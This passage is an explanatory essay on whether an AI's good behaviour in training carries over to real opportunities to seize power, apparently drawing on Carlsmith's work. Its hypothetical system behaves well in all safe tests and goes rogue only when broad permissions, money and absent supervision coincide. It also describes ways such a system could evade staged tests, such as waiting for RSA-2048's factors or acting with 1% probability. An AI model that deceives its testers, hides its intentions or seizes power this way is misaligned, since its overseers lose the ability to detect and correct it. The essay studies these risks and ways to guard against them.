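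The other weakness is that an AI pursuing a long-term goal under a set of prohibitions searches for the most effective plan they allow, whereas ordinary pictures of cats aren't chosen to get past a classifier. If the AI's filter wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000 and the AI considers 10,000 harmful plans, about ten get through, and it is likely to choose from the effective ones. Researchers call this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour. The filter's average accuracy on randomly chosen actions is a poor measure of this risk.

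Developers can partly control the size of the leap. Carlsmith recommends that they increase an AI's abilities only where it has no rogue options, then test the improved system thoroughly before exposing it to dangerous inputs. He compares this to giving a kind and honest person a chance to steal your money, which is less risky if you haven't first given them an experimental drug that increases intelligence. An AI could still become much more capable by escaping and improving itself, but escaping would already be rogue behaviour, so the AI that has to refuse is the less capable one that hasn't yet escaped.

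### Permissions, money and nobody watching

The reasoning about café prices also applies to the leap, though none of these writers treats it as a new combination of familiar parts. An opportunity to seize power might consist of broad permissions, a large budget and no supervision. An agent could encounter each of these in training but never all three at once. Whether its good conduct in training carries over then depends on how the parts combine.

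Carlsmith gives a benign example. An AI has access to a button that would give it more computing power, which would help it with almost any task. Its developers train it not to press the button, but they never let it talk to fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. To test whether its restraint will survive the first such conversation, they can also keep fans of three other teams out of training, then check that the AI doesn't press the button when it talks to them. If it doesn't, and it isn't deceiving anyone, there is no special reason to expect trouble with Dolphins fans.

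The example works because the team a person supports has nothing to do with their reasons for pressing the button. Permissions, money and supervision are different, because they determine whether a bid for power would succeed. Two hypothetical systems show why this matters.

The first system is slightly careless. With narrow permissions, little money and a supervisor present, it misuses its position in 0.002% of cases. Each circumstance that favours misuse multiplies the odds by seven. This adds a constant to the logarithm of the odds, so the system follows an additive rule.

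The second system has a goal that more power would help it achieve. It would gain as much from a successful bid for power as it would lose from a failed one, so it tries only if its chance of success is above one half. Narrow permissions, lack of money and a supervisor each stop an attempt 90% of the time. When one of these circumstances turns in the system's favour, that figure falls to 5%. The chance of success is the product of the chances of getting past each obstacle.

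| Favourable circumstances | First system: rate of misuse | Second system: chance of success | Second system: what it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002% | 0.1% | Behaves well |
| Any one | 0.014% | 1% | Behaves well |
| Any two | 0.1% | 9% | Behaves well |
| All three | 0.7% | 86% | Goes rogue |

Developers can test seven of the eight combinations safely. From the first system's lapses in those tests, they can estimate how much each circumstance matters and predict the rate in the last row without risking a trial there. Training on those seven combinations also helps. If it cut the odds of misuse to a tenth in each of them, then under the additive rule it would also cut the odds to a tenth in the untested one. Measuring such low rates would take many trials, since the first row would produce about one lapse in 50,000, but it is possible in principle.

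The second system passes every test, as would a third system that never wanted power, and no one could tell the second and third apart using data from the seven safe combinations, however much they had. A developer who compared the first two systems on test results would prefer the second. The interaction between the circumstances follows from having a goal that power would serve and estimating the odds correctly, so it doesn't depend on a quirk of training.

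None of this shows that real systems have such goals. A system that did might also misjudge its chances and reveal itself when only two of the three favourable circumstances were present. Carlsmith adds that a system that wants power might not seek it even when the odds are good, because its aversion to the means could outweigh that desire. But the aversion would have to hold where the temptation is strongest, and training can't include that case.

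A capable system could make matters worse by representing the conjunction directly, as a single feature meaning "this time it is real", instead of responding to permissions, money and supervision separately. If its judgement were accurate, the feature would be absent from every safe input, because a real opportunity makes an input dangerous by definition. In the café example, this feature corresponds to the extra-large tea, whose price even a strictly additive rule does not determine.

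### Staging the opportunity

The argument that these situations can't be rehearsed assumes that an AI can accurately judge whether an opportunity to go rogue is real, but it may be mistaken. Developers could build a convincing imitation, which Carlsmith calls a fake rogue option, and watch what the AI does. If this worked in general, it would go a long way towards solving the problem, because people could safely see how an AI behaves on dangerous inputs.

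An imitation of a high-stakes situation has to fool the AI, and Carlsmith doubts that people can count on fooling one that is smarter than they are. Some signs of reality are far easier to check than to fake. RSA-2048, for example, is a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. An AI that would go rogue only in a future with much more advanced technology could wait until it saw the factors. It could check them by multiplying, but testers today have no way to produce them. Waiting also has a disadvantage for the AI, because people may use the time to improve their defences.

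Even perfect imitations can miss rare behavior if they are too expensive to run many times. Suppose testers run ten, and the AI later meets 990 real opportunities that look just the same. An AI that seized every opportunity would fail the first test, but one that acted on each with 1% probability would pass all ten about 90% of the time, and would then almost certainly act on at least one of the real opportunities.

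If an AI recognizes that a high-stakes situation is simulated, its behavior provides no evidence about its goals, just as a maze with the cheese in the corner can't show whether a mouse is seeking the cheese or the corner. Current models already voice suspicions that they are being tested. Instead of building a convincing simulation, developers could alter the AI's internal activity to change what it believes. They could also add random noise to its parameters or activity in the hope of disrupting a pretence. Carlsmith sees some value in both methods but doesn't rely on either.

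If an AI fails a staged test and developers train it on that test until it behaves, they may teach it not to go rogue or merely to recognize staged situations. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes training on a test from using it only to judge a finished system. Judging finished systems also creates some pressure towards AIs that hide their intentions, because developers discard the methods that produce failures and keep the ones that don't, but he expects that pressure to be much weaker and to build up more slowly than the pressure from training on the test.

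### Noticing that two goals disagree

Staging is meant to produce the missing evidence in advance. The alternative is to do without that evidence and have the system detect when its absence matters. The help-seeking agent in CoinRun failed at this because it asked for help when a situation was unfamiliar, and a misplaced coin wasn't unfamiliar enough. A better trigger would be ambiguity, where two goals that fit the training data equally well lead to different actions in the current situation.

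Developers could train two reward models for the mouse on the same mazes, while pushing them to disagree as much as possible on new mazes without reward labels. One might reward reaching the cheese and the other reaching the corner. The mouse could carry on whenever both models gave the highest reward to the same route, however strange the maze looked, and stop to ask a person when they differed. If one maze in 1,000 were ambiguous, a person would answer ten questions for every 10,000 mazes.

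Stuart Armstrong's work on concept extrapolation belongs to this approach. It concerns how to extend a concept from training to situations where features that used to occur together no longer do. Benjamin Plaut's agenda on caution is also relevant, because a system that has noticed an ambiguity still needs a safe way to respond, such as asking a person or choosing the action that does least harm under either goal. This kind of caution also suits Carlsmith's strange motives, because if one model of the AI's rules tracked honesty and another tracked schmonesty, they would disagree in exactly the odd cases where the difference matters.

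The method depends on having a good set of candidate goals. Several copies of a network trained in the usual way tend to share the same preferences, so they aren't enough. Pushing the models to disagree helps only with differences they can represent, which in CoinRun may not have included the position of the coin. If the candidates disagree about everything, though, the system will never stop asking.

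The high-stakes case is easier in one respect, because people can name the two goals in advance. "Never seize power" and "seize power when it will work" lead to the same behaviour on every safe input and different behaviour on dangerous ones. A separate program could therefore watch for broad permissions, large sums and absent supervision, and block any action that combines them until someone approves it. The program has to be separate because a system with the second goal would have no reason to report the opportunity. Someone also has to be available to approve the action, even though absent supervision is one of the three conditions that create the opportunity.
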